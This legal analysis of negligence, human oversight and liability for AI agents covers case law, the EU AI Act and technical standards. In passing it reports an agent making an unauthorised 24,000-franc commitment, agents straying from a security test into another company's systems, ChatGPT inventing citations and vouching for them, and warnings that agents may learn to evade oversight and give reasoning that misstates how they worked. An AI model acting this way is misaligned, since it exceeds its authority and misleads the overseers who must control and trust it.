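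American courts have traditionally measured doctors, and often other professionals, against what competent members of their profession do, so professional custom comes close to being the standard of care. An accountant who uses an agent would normally face expert evidence about how competent accountants supervise such tools. Handing the work to an agent does not lower that standard. Developers may not benefit from professional custom. Herbosch says they should meet a high standard as professionals, but notes that courts have historically hesitated to treat programmers as professionals.

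A statute can carry more weight than custom. In most American states, breaking a safety law without an excuse is negligence in itself if the legislature meant the law to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect the kind of person who was hurt. In other states, it is only evidence of negligence. Obeying the law helps a defendant but rarely proves reasonable care, since the legislature may have set only a minimum.

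Technical standards are usually voluntary, and courts treat them as evidence of what careful organisations do. Htin would go further and treat following any widely recognised standard as reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. His examples include the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST (the US standards institute) and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. He cites a Texas statute that already protects developers who follow such frameworks, but that protection is a defence against the state's attorney general and does not bind a court hearing a negligence claim. A jury also could not determine from a general risk-management framework whether checking one payment in fifty was enough.

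A developer's contract terms can also be evidence of what the deployer knew. If the developer instructed customers in those terms to have a person review payments, a deployer that ignored the instruction can hardly claim it was unaware of the need for review.

American courts generally let juries see a company's own policy but do not treat it as the legal standard, because a company with a strict policy would otherwise be worse off than one with none. The policy can still help the claimant. If the bookkeeping firm's manual tells staff to telephone before changing a supplier's bank details, and nobody applied that rule to the agent, the manual shows that the firm knew the risk and considered the call practical. A policy written after the loss is less damaging, because federal courts in the US do not let claimants use later improvements to prove negligence, though claimants may use them to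 rebut a claim that the improvement was impossible.

### Causation

The claimant must next show that proper oversight would probably have prevented the loss. In *Carroll Towing*, two of the tugs that came to help had pumps and could have kept the *Anna C* afloat if somebody aboard had told them about the leak.

The bookkeeping firm's clients could easily prove that a telephone call to the supplier would have prevented the loss, because the real supplier would have said that its bank details had not changed. It would be harder to prove that having someone approve the payments would have prevented it, because a clerk looking at a £900 invoice from a familiar supplier might not have noticed anything wrong. Herbosch points out more generally that people also make mistakes, so the harm might have happened even if the deployer had not relied on the agent. The useful evidence is what the approval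 screen would have displayed, how long reviewers normally spent on each decision and how often they had caught similar errors.

A claimant need only prove causation as "more likely than not", but even this standard can let a deployer skip a worthwhile precaution for years without paying damages. Suppose reviewers catch three in ten errors of a certain kind, and the review is cheap. The Hand formula may well require the review, but in any single case the error would probably have got past the reviewer anyway, so the claimant loses on causation. Some courts avoid this in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery. Herbosch would extend such rules to AI in fields like medicine that already have them, but acknowledges that courts have mainly kept them to malpractice, which leaves other victims with the ordinary burden of proof. Repeated errors help a claimant somewhat,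 since a hundred false payments give a reviewer a hundred opportunities to notice, although a clerk who accepted the new account the first time may well accept it every time.

The harm must also be of the same general kind as the risk that made the conduct careless. American claims can fail because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unforeseeable. A fraudster's crime would not normally protect the bookkeeping firm from liability, because checks on bank details are meant to prevent fraud. One party's carelessness also does not necessarily excuse another's. Tesla argued in one case that a driver's negligence relieved it of liability for an accident involving a semi-autonomous car. Herbosch doubts that such arguments will matter much in AI cases, because American law can hold a defendant liable for enabling somebody else's negligence.

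### When nobody can check the output

Htin argues that the Hand formula breaks down when nobody can check what an AI system produces. He imagines a hospital tool that detects tumours from patterns humans cannot see. A doctor cannot verify the finding by looking at the scan, so B, the burden of taking precautions, "effectively approaches infinity" and the hospital arguably owes no review. Developers have a similar problem, because they cannot inspect a model with billions of parameters line by line. Because B is then undefined, Htin expects courts to reason backwards from the accident and assume that somebody left out a precaution.

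The objection is right about one precaution, reading the output and judging it. Other precautions still have ordinary costs. The hospital could test the tool on old scans with known outcomes, or order a biopsy before anyone operates. The reduction in P is usually harder to estimate than the cost, because few deployers know how many errors an extra check would catch. Courts routinely deal with missing evidence of this kind.

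Herbosch replies that courts already judge technologies and treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors often cannot say why one patient recovered and another did not, and the law does not expect them to save everyone. A court considers whether the doctor took an unacceptable risk. Where nobody can supervise an agent effectively, Herbosch looks instead at the decision to deploy it and keep using it. This is the most useful idea in his analysis, because it stops a deployer from using the opacity of a tool it chose as an excuse. Abungu makes a similar argument about developers, who choose opaque designs because they perform better. But the simpler designs he mentions, such as decision trees, could not do most of what an AI agent does, so a court would learn more by asking whether the developer should have released the agent with so much freedom.

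The comparison with medicine is limited because a malpractice court can hear from other doctors and consult decades of outcomes, while a court judging the oversight of agents has little of either. Herbosch also assumes "weak" AI that performs specific tasks and causes readily identifiable harms, and he accepts that more autonomous systems could make even the category of harm unpredictable. OpenAI's agents, which began with a security test and ended up inside another company's systems, are hard to fit to that assumption. The publicity makes the assumption somewhat more reasonable, because unauthorised access is now a known category of harm.

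LaCasse reports that most of the witnesses at a Senate hearing on 30 September expected frontier systems to outgrow their developers' ability to control them, even in test environments. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger to third parties. Negligence law has never required anyone to eliminate danger. It treats running an agent as a breach if the danger that remains despite reasonable care outweighs the benefits, and otherwise leaves the loss with the victim. Ramakrishnan, writing about the models on which agents run, offers a qualified defence of negligence law as a way to govern AI.

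Htin wants to keep negligence but replace the vague burden of "oversight" with three duties. Deployers would have to design the human's job around what people can do. For example, a judge using a sentencing tool might have to write down their reasoning before seeing its score, a loan officer would see when the system was unsure, and staff would practise on simulated failures. Htin thinks the breach would be "mathematically evident" if a deployer skipped these steps to save money. That is too strong, since the claimant would still have to show that the steps reduce errors. But the duty gives a court something more specific to check than whether someone signed an approval form.

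Htin's second duty falls on developers. If a harm were unexplained, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it proved that it had followed a recognised standard. American courts already let juries infer negligence from accidents that do not normally happen without it, such as a barrel falling from a warehouse window. That doctrine fits AI agents badly because even a carefully built agent makes mistakes, so Htin's presumption would change the law. It could also reward developers for documenting compliance rather than for taking care. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a developer should not escape liability merely because it complied with a standard that was too weak.

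Developers and deployers share the third duty, which is to monitor agents in use, fix newly discovered faults and report serious failures and near misses to a central database. Ignorance of the database would be no defence. This duty would need the least new law, because courts already expect a business to act on known hazards. But someone would have to build the database and persuade companies to report their own failures to it.

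### A duty built into the agent

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would place more of the burden on how the developer designs the tool. Yao discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay, and spent nearly €4,000 to attend. He had authorised the goal, but nobody had shown him the commitment before the agent made it.

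Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent Standard", developers would have to build in four things:

- a confirmation step before any action that is irreversible, financially significant, legally consequential or likely to affect third parties;
- clear signs of uncertainty, with sources, when the agent gives advice that someone may rely on;
- regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal;
- tamper-evident logs of instructions, actions, permissions and approvals.

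Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex ask for approval before some technical steps, such as running a command. Yao argues that these may not be the steps that matter legally. For example, an agent might need permission to edit a file but not to publish an accusation about someone.

A user who switches the agent to an autonomous mode would bear more of the blame if the choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. A general instruction to "send replies autonomously" would not excuse a design that let the agent invent and send defamatory claims. If logs were missing, a court could infer that they would have hurt the case of whoever controlled the logging.

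Yao's analysis requires less technical understanding from a court than the other two. Judges and juries can establish whether a confirmation screen existed without knowing how the model works, though they would find it harder to establish whether the screen was effective. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirming everything and that nobody has tested the standard against actual judgments. Even if a developer built a flawless confirmation step, a deployer could still assign it to a clerk who has three seconds for each decision.

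Yao also compares a user who sets only the goal to a client who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Alone, this comparison would reward users for supervising less. It also overlooks the fact that an injured person can sue a contractor but not an AI agent. Yao reduces the problem by letting courts cut the recovery of a user who knowingly gave an agent blanket authority to pay or sign contracts. The same reasoning should apply when the deployer is the defendant. If the payments agent had no confirmation step for new bank details, that may be the developer's fault, but a bookkeeping firm that knew this and still connected the agent to its clients' accounts was also careless, and a jury could divide the loss between them.

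## What courts have made of human checking so far

Judges have mostly examined human checking in cases about tools simpler than an AI agent. Lawyers filed citations that a chatbot had invented, doctors at health insurers allegedly approved automated denials in bulk, and drivers looked away from the road while their cars steered themselves. In each case the person's job was to catch the system's mistakes, so these are the cases that most closely resemble a dispute about overseeing an agent.

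### Lawyers who filed invented citations

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury he blamed on a serving cart. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, his lawyers responded with a brief that cited several decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got them from ChatGPT. He asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases.

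In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 after the lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must act as gatekeepers for what they file. He was more critical of the lawyers for standing by the cases after Avianca reported that it could not find them, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had come clean early.

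Later courts have also punished lawyers both for failing to check AI output and for evading questions about it. In February 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 after she used AI to write most or all of a reply brief, did not verify it, and was "not forthcoming" when the judges asked her to explain. Two lawyers before the Sixth Circuit disputed the clerk's authority to demand an explanation and did not withdraw their citations. The court made them jointly liable for their opponents' legal fees in three appeals, according to Mondaq's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*. A negligence court would treat a cover-up differently, because hiding an error afterwards cannot have caused the original loss. But it can increase the loss, and a jury is unlikely to forgive it.

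The leading English decision is *Ayinde* (2025), in which the High Court dealt with two cases together. In one, a solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The judges held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even if someone else used the tool.

In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, considered two more cases of false citations. It took *Ayinde* as its guide, and the solicitors' regulator will investigate two solicitors as a result, the Law Gazette reported. One solicitor could not explain how a fake case name got into his document. The tribunal has since changed its forms, according to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*. Lawyers must now sign a statement of truth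 that each authority exists, can be found from the citation given, and supports the point it is cited for.

That form describes adequate checking more precisely than anything else in these cases, and a deployer could copy the method. The bookkeeping firm could have whoever releases the first payment to a new account sign a statement that the supplier exists, that the account belongs to the supplier and that the invoice matches an order. A false signed statement is much harder to excuse than a click on "approve".

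But citations are unusually easy to check. A reviewer can look one up in a public database in a few minutes, and an invented case is indisputably wrong. The judges therefore did not need to weigh the burden of checking against the risk, as a negligence court would. Their reasoning applies fairly directly to output that a reviewer can compare with a reliable record, such as a bank account number, but much less to an agent's choice of which job applicants to interview.

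### Whether supervisors and firms answer for it

The lawyer who filed the document usually pays the fine, and the firm often does too. Rule 11, which governs the honesty of filings in US federal courts, makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, so the firm in *Mata* shared the fine.

State courts have reached similar results. On 23 June 2026 a New York appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $8,000 and his firm $2,500 (Mealey's, *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions*, 2026). The lawyer admitted that he had not verified the research (Loudon, *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing*, 2026). Another court publicly reprimanded a lawyer and the firm and ordered them to pay more than $47,000 in their opponents' fees (UIC Law Library, *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*). In England, the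 judge in *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar* referred two solicitors and their firm to the regulator (Solicitor News, *Judge refers solicitors to SRA over AI-generated fake case citations*).

Courts less often punish an individual supervisor who did not write the filing. In April 2026, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang in San Francisco fined Lenden Webb primarily for failing to oversee another lawyer at his firm who had filed invented citations. The Law Reporters' *US Judge Rules Senior Lawyers Liable for AI-related Errors by Junior Staff* (2026) identified Webb as the firm's managing partner. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) called the case apparently rare.

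The English tribunal stated the principle more broadly. The Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations* quotes the tribunal as saying that a lawyer who delegates work "remains responsible for the supervision of their work and for ensuring its accuracy". If courts applied that to other professions, the partner who assigned the payments agent to a clerk could not answer a complaint by blaming the clerk.

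Faulty citations in a brief do not always lead to discipline for the lawyers who supervised it. In *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect*, the judge ordered the defendant's lawyer, her firm and her supervisor to explain a brief with inaccurate or invented citations, according to New York Courts. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the judge set out the duties of supervising lawyers and firms but concluded that no disciplinary investigation was warranted.

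A written policy is weak protection if nobody checks that people follow it. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a firm of roughly 440 lawyers whose policy told anyone using AI to "meticulously review" the output. Several of its lawyers had published articles about the danger. One of them still drafted a filing in which the other side identified fourteen invented or misrepresented authorities, and another court had previously sanctioned the same lawyer over at least twelve invalid citations. Wealthy firms make these errors too. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* reports that in April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prominent firms, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a filing with AI-invented citations.

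The other side can also lose money by missing the error. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for invented citations and quotations. The ABA Journal reported that the court refused to award legal fees to the opposing lawyers, partly because they had not alerted it to the fakes and seemed to have learned of them only from the court. A deployer might try a similar argument against a business customer that paid an agent's obviously wrong invoice.

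### Health insurers and the 1.2-second review

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. ProPublica took the figures from company documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

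Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The patients who sued say it picked out treatments that did not match preset criteria, and that doctors then denied them in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputes this account. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes PxDx as a "simple process" that speeds up payments. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

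The main ruling so far is *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna Corporation* (2025). In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed at least part of the case to proceed. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. Judge Dale Drozd therefore did not decide whether any doctor spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as the plaintiffs allege.

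According to the plaintiffs, Cigna's policies stated that a medical director would determine whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors were the ones using PxDx. Drozd held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan, even assuming Cigna had discretion to interpret it.

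Drozd used the alleged 1.2-second review time when considering a California statute that allows only a qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that, if the allegation was true, the doctors could not even provide oversight of the algorithm. This is close to a judicial description of nominal oversight. The reviewers were qualified, and no one has alleged that they lacked the authority to disagree, but they had no time to use their expertise or authority.

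Three plaintiffs could not continue with their claims about PxDx because a Cigna medical officer testified that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letter existed for them. The plaintiffs did not rebut this evidence. Drozd also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend, because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment.

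The case is still some way from a decision on the facts. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action. The existing schedule set the trial for November 2027.

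The case against UnitedHealth concerns a prediction tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with similar patients and estimates how much care they will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the public health insurance for older Americans. They allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors and threatened to fire staff who departed from the tool's estimates. They also allege that patients win more than 90% of appeals against denials, though people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who do not. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that UnitedHealth says its medical directors make the decisions.

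In February 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2025). Because federal Medicare law already governs how insurers make coverage decisions, Judge John Tunheim could not allow state-law claims that required him to decide whether using the AI tool nH Predict was reasonable. The two surviving claims rest on UnitedHealth documents that told customers "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions. Those claims could proceed because a court can decide whether the company kept that promise without deciding what good oversight would have been.

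Deployers should be careful about what they promise. A firm that tells clients "our staff review every payment" may break that promise even if its controls are sensible. A more modest promise, such as "we check new bank details by telephone", is easier to keep and to prove.

In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), to produce its AI Review Board's documents about nH Predict and to name the board's members. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about this care, and documents showing whether the tool was designed to replace doctors' decisions. It does not have to produce the source code. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins left open whether nH Predict made the decisions. At a hearing on 1 September the court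 let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

A reviewer's formal power to disagree can be worthless if their incentives discourage them from using it. If the bookkeeping firm measured its clerk on payments released per hour, the clients' lawyers would want those performance records more than the agent's code.

### The Uber safety driver

In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the system failed, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

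The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed how it classified her, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision of its drivers as a contributing factor. It also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the crash.

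Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, which had settled with Herzberg's family. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Because there was no trial, no court decided whether Uber had given her a job that a person could reliably do.

### A jury divides the fault

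In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Electrek reported that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

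The victims settled with McGee but took Tesla to trial. They argued that it had let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system was not designed for, done too little to keep them attentive and oversold what the car could do. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", according to Carscoops.

In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensatory damages was $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, CBT News reported. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

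Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026. Business groups want the court to reject what they see as a new duty to adopt non-standard safety features, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The main association of property and casualty insurers joined them in the Chamber's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve the punitive award.

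### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what the system did. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the system. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, after which many accounts focused on the operators' mistakes and neglected how the automation had shaped those mistakes.

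Htin calls such a person a "liability sponge" and uses Vasquez as the main example. People who watch a mostly reliable system for hours tend to lose attention, so Htin thinks a regulator who requires constant vigilance is in effect requiring a breach of duty. Htin also describes social workers who use algorithms to assess families. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the algorithm and a child is hurt, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates.

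Vasquez's employer gave her a badly designed job, but she is a weaker example of a worker who lacked control. She had a brake pedal, and watching a show was a choice as well as a lapse of attention. The argument that a worker lacked control is stronger for a clerk with four hundred approvals a day, who might try hard and still miss a false invoice. That argument depends on whether a diligent person in the same job could have prevented the harm.

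Who takes the blame also depends on the kind of case. In a criminal prosecution or a disciplinary hearing, the overseer can be the only one punished. In a negligence claim, blaming an employee rarely protects the employer, which is vicariously liable for the employee's carelessness at work. If the bookkeeping firm proves that its clerk was careless in releasing the payments, it helps prove the clients' case. A developer has more to gain from blaming the overseer, because the overseer usually works for somebody else or, like McGee, is a customer.

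*Benavides* shows that the tactic can fail. McGee plainly should have been watching the road, and the jury assigned him about two thirds of the fault. But the jury also held Tesla responsible, and once punitive damages are included, Tesla owes far more than McGee's share of the compensation. A developer that relies on a person to supervise its product may have to show that the product helped that person do so.

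### How far these rulings reach

A person's presence or signature did not settle the matter in any of these cases. LoDuca signed the brief, and Cigna said that its doctors approved the denials. The judges asked whether the reviewer had looked at anything besides the system's output and had enough time to form a view. Where a business had promised that a person would decide, the judges also compared the promise with what that person allegedly did.

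These decisions vary in authority. Sanctions enforce a lawyer's duty to the court, so a judge can impose them without finding that a client lost money or that a check would have been worth its cost. An appeals court's ruling can bind the trial courts below it on what lawyers must do, but it does not set the standard of care for a bookkeeping firm. Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability* presents the English tribunal's decision as a guide to how courts may treat professional negligence claims. That seems right for lawyers and plausible for accountants, but a client who sued would still have to prove that the missing check caused a loss.

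A pleading ruling only determines whether a claim can continue. Other judges may adopt Drozd's reading of Cigna's promise, but US district judges do not bind one another. His remark about the 1.2 seconds carries even less weight because Cigna may still disprove the figure. He also did not set a minimum review time, so it is unclear from his ruling whether 12 seconds or two minutes would have been enough.

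A jury verdict binds only the parties, and Vasquez's guilty plea set no precedent. Jurors generally do not explain their decisions, so the 33% share of fault in *Benavides* does not show whether the jury objected most to the weak attention checks, the choice of roads or the marketing. Insurers and defendants will still take the verdict into account, because a verdict of that size affects what people pay to settle similar claims. If the Eleventh Circuit rules on the design arguments, its reasons will matter more as precedent than the verdict, although Florida courts have the last word on Florida law.

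Applying these cases to AI agents requires an analogy. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal heard no evidence about how anyone oversaw the chatbot. The lawyers and doctors were supposed to give prior approval, and the drivers were supposed to provide live monitoring. None of these defendants relied on later review, so a firm that checks one payment in fifty every Friday cannot learn from these cases whether a judge would consider sampling enough.

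## What laws, regulators and standards ask of overseers

Because the cases leave so much undecided, a judge or insurer may take a measure of adequate oversight from a statute, a regulator's guidance or a technical standard. Few of these texts are legally binding yet. The most detailed rules, in the EU AI Act, start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest, and most of the others are voluntary. In a negligence claim, they can still be evidence of which precautions were known and practical, and an insurer can write any of them into a policy.

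### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk. It classes an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments as high-risk only if the agent also assesses creditworthiness. Even if the bookkeeping firm were in the EU, these duties would probably never apply to its payments agent.

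Article 14 applies to the "provider", which roughly means the developer. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
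- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Even if a developer builds all of this into a recruitment agent, the overseer can still approve every shortlist without reading it. The European Commission's *Article 26* addresses part of that problem by requiring the deployer to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

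Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act mentions time, though oversight is only nominal without it. Article 14 covers information and Article 26 covers authority, but a court would have to read "support" in Article 26 generously to conclude that reviewers must also have enough time for each decision. If the allegations against Cigna are true, its doctors had the competence and authority to review claims but spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

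Deployers must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. A claimant in England usually has six years to sue for negligence or breach of contract, so a deployer that deletes its logs after six months may lose the evidence it needs to defend itself.

Article 14 specifies how many reviewers are needed for only one kind of system, AI that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. This is the strictest form of prior approval, and it is workable because each match is a single, visible result that a person can compare with a photograph.

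### When the duties start

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in Annex I products now start on 2 August 2028. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026. Its preamble cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the delay. The regulation does not amend Article 14 or Article 26.

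High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A recruitment agent released in November 2027 could stay outside Article 14 for years, although a developer that regularly replaces the underlying model will find it hard to argue that the design has not changed significantly. Developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

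Since February 2025, Article 4 has applied to every business that deploys AI, including a bookkeeping firm in the EU. It covers "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly. The Omnibus weakened the duty, so deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A firm that gave its payments clerk no training would be in breach, but one that ran a poor course might not be.

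### Steps that nobody sees

Article 14 fits a system that produces a result for a person to act on better than it fits an agent that acts on its own. Suppose an employer asks an agent to fill thirty interview slots from six hundred applications. The agent reads the applications, searches the web for some of the candidates, rejects 570 people and emails the rest. If it rejected someone because it found a news story about another person with the same name, the mistake happened in a search that no person saw. The overseer can override the list of thirty or press the stop button, but has no reason to do either, because the list doesn't show the mistake.

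The principle behind Article 14, that oversight must match the level of autonomy, still works for such an agent. An agent that takes more steps by itself needs stronger measures, but the Article doesn't specify which steps a person must see. Nannini and colleagues note that neither the Act nor the draft standards define an "agent", and that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents by early 2026. They also warn that an agent trained by trial and reward may learn to evade oversight. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. That is a strict reading, but it is hard to see how anyone could monitor such an agent for anomalies, as the Article requires.

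Displaying the agent's account of its reasoning only partly solves the problem. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, cites Anthropic research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. A list of the searches the agent ran and the files it opened is better evidence than its explanation. In the recruitment example, the overseer would need to see the link to the news story next to the rejected candidate's name.

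### Technical standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail missing from the AI Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements. The standard remains voluntary, and because the presumption covers only compliance with the Act, it would not settle a negligence claim.

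Nannini and colleagues report that prEN 18229-1 was still a confidential working draft in early 2026, and that the standards bodies hoped to finish by the end of the year. Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that the delay to the high-risk duties gives the standards bodies time to publish. The drafters have publicly recognised that agents raise distinct problems, but The Future Society, a policy group that Nannini and colleagues cite, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". A court would be unlikely to blame a deployer for not following a confidential draft. European firms can already read a guideline on Article 14 published by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

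The standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing ISO/IEC 42105, a guidance document on human oversight of AI systems. Such guidance contains recommendations, not requirements, so an auditor cannot certify a firm against it as they can against ISO/IEC 42001. An insurer that wants to cite it should name a published edition, because drafts change.

In the United States, the usual reference is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, which is voluntary for businesses. An organisation that follows it defines who oversees each AI system, trains them, documents and assesses how the oversight works, and makes someone responsible for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These steps are sensible for agents too, but the framework predates their widespread use and does not specify how often a person should check one that runs for days. The bookkeeping firm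 could comply by writing down its Friday check of one payment in fifty and reviewing that procedure once a year.

NIST began an initiative on AI agents in 2026, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies how to secure agents. The request created no duties. Bengio and colleagues summarise some of the answers. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Perplexity and Anthropic both identified approval fatigue as a core weakness, because people who see too many confirmation prompts start to approve them without looking. These companies sell agents and benefit if customers have to approve less, but their evidence is more credible because they are describing a failure of their own products' main safeguard.

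### Britain's Financial Conduct Authority

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, has chosen not to make special rules for AI. The FCA explains on its website that it will rely on existing frameworks because detailed rules would suit a fast-moving technology badly. It published two pieces of guidance on those frameworks this autumn. *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice to help firms apply the existing rules, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

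Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed. Some of these products need FCA authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they gain new abilities. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) concludes that technology companies could become subject to financial regulation. A bookkeeping firm whose agent sends payments for clients should check whether it is providing a regulated service.

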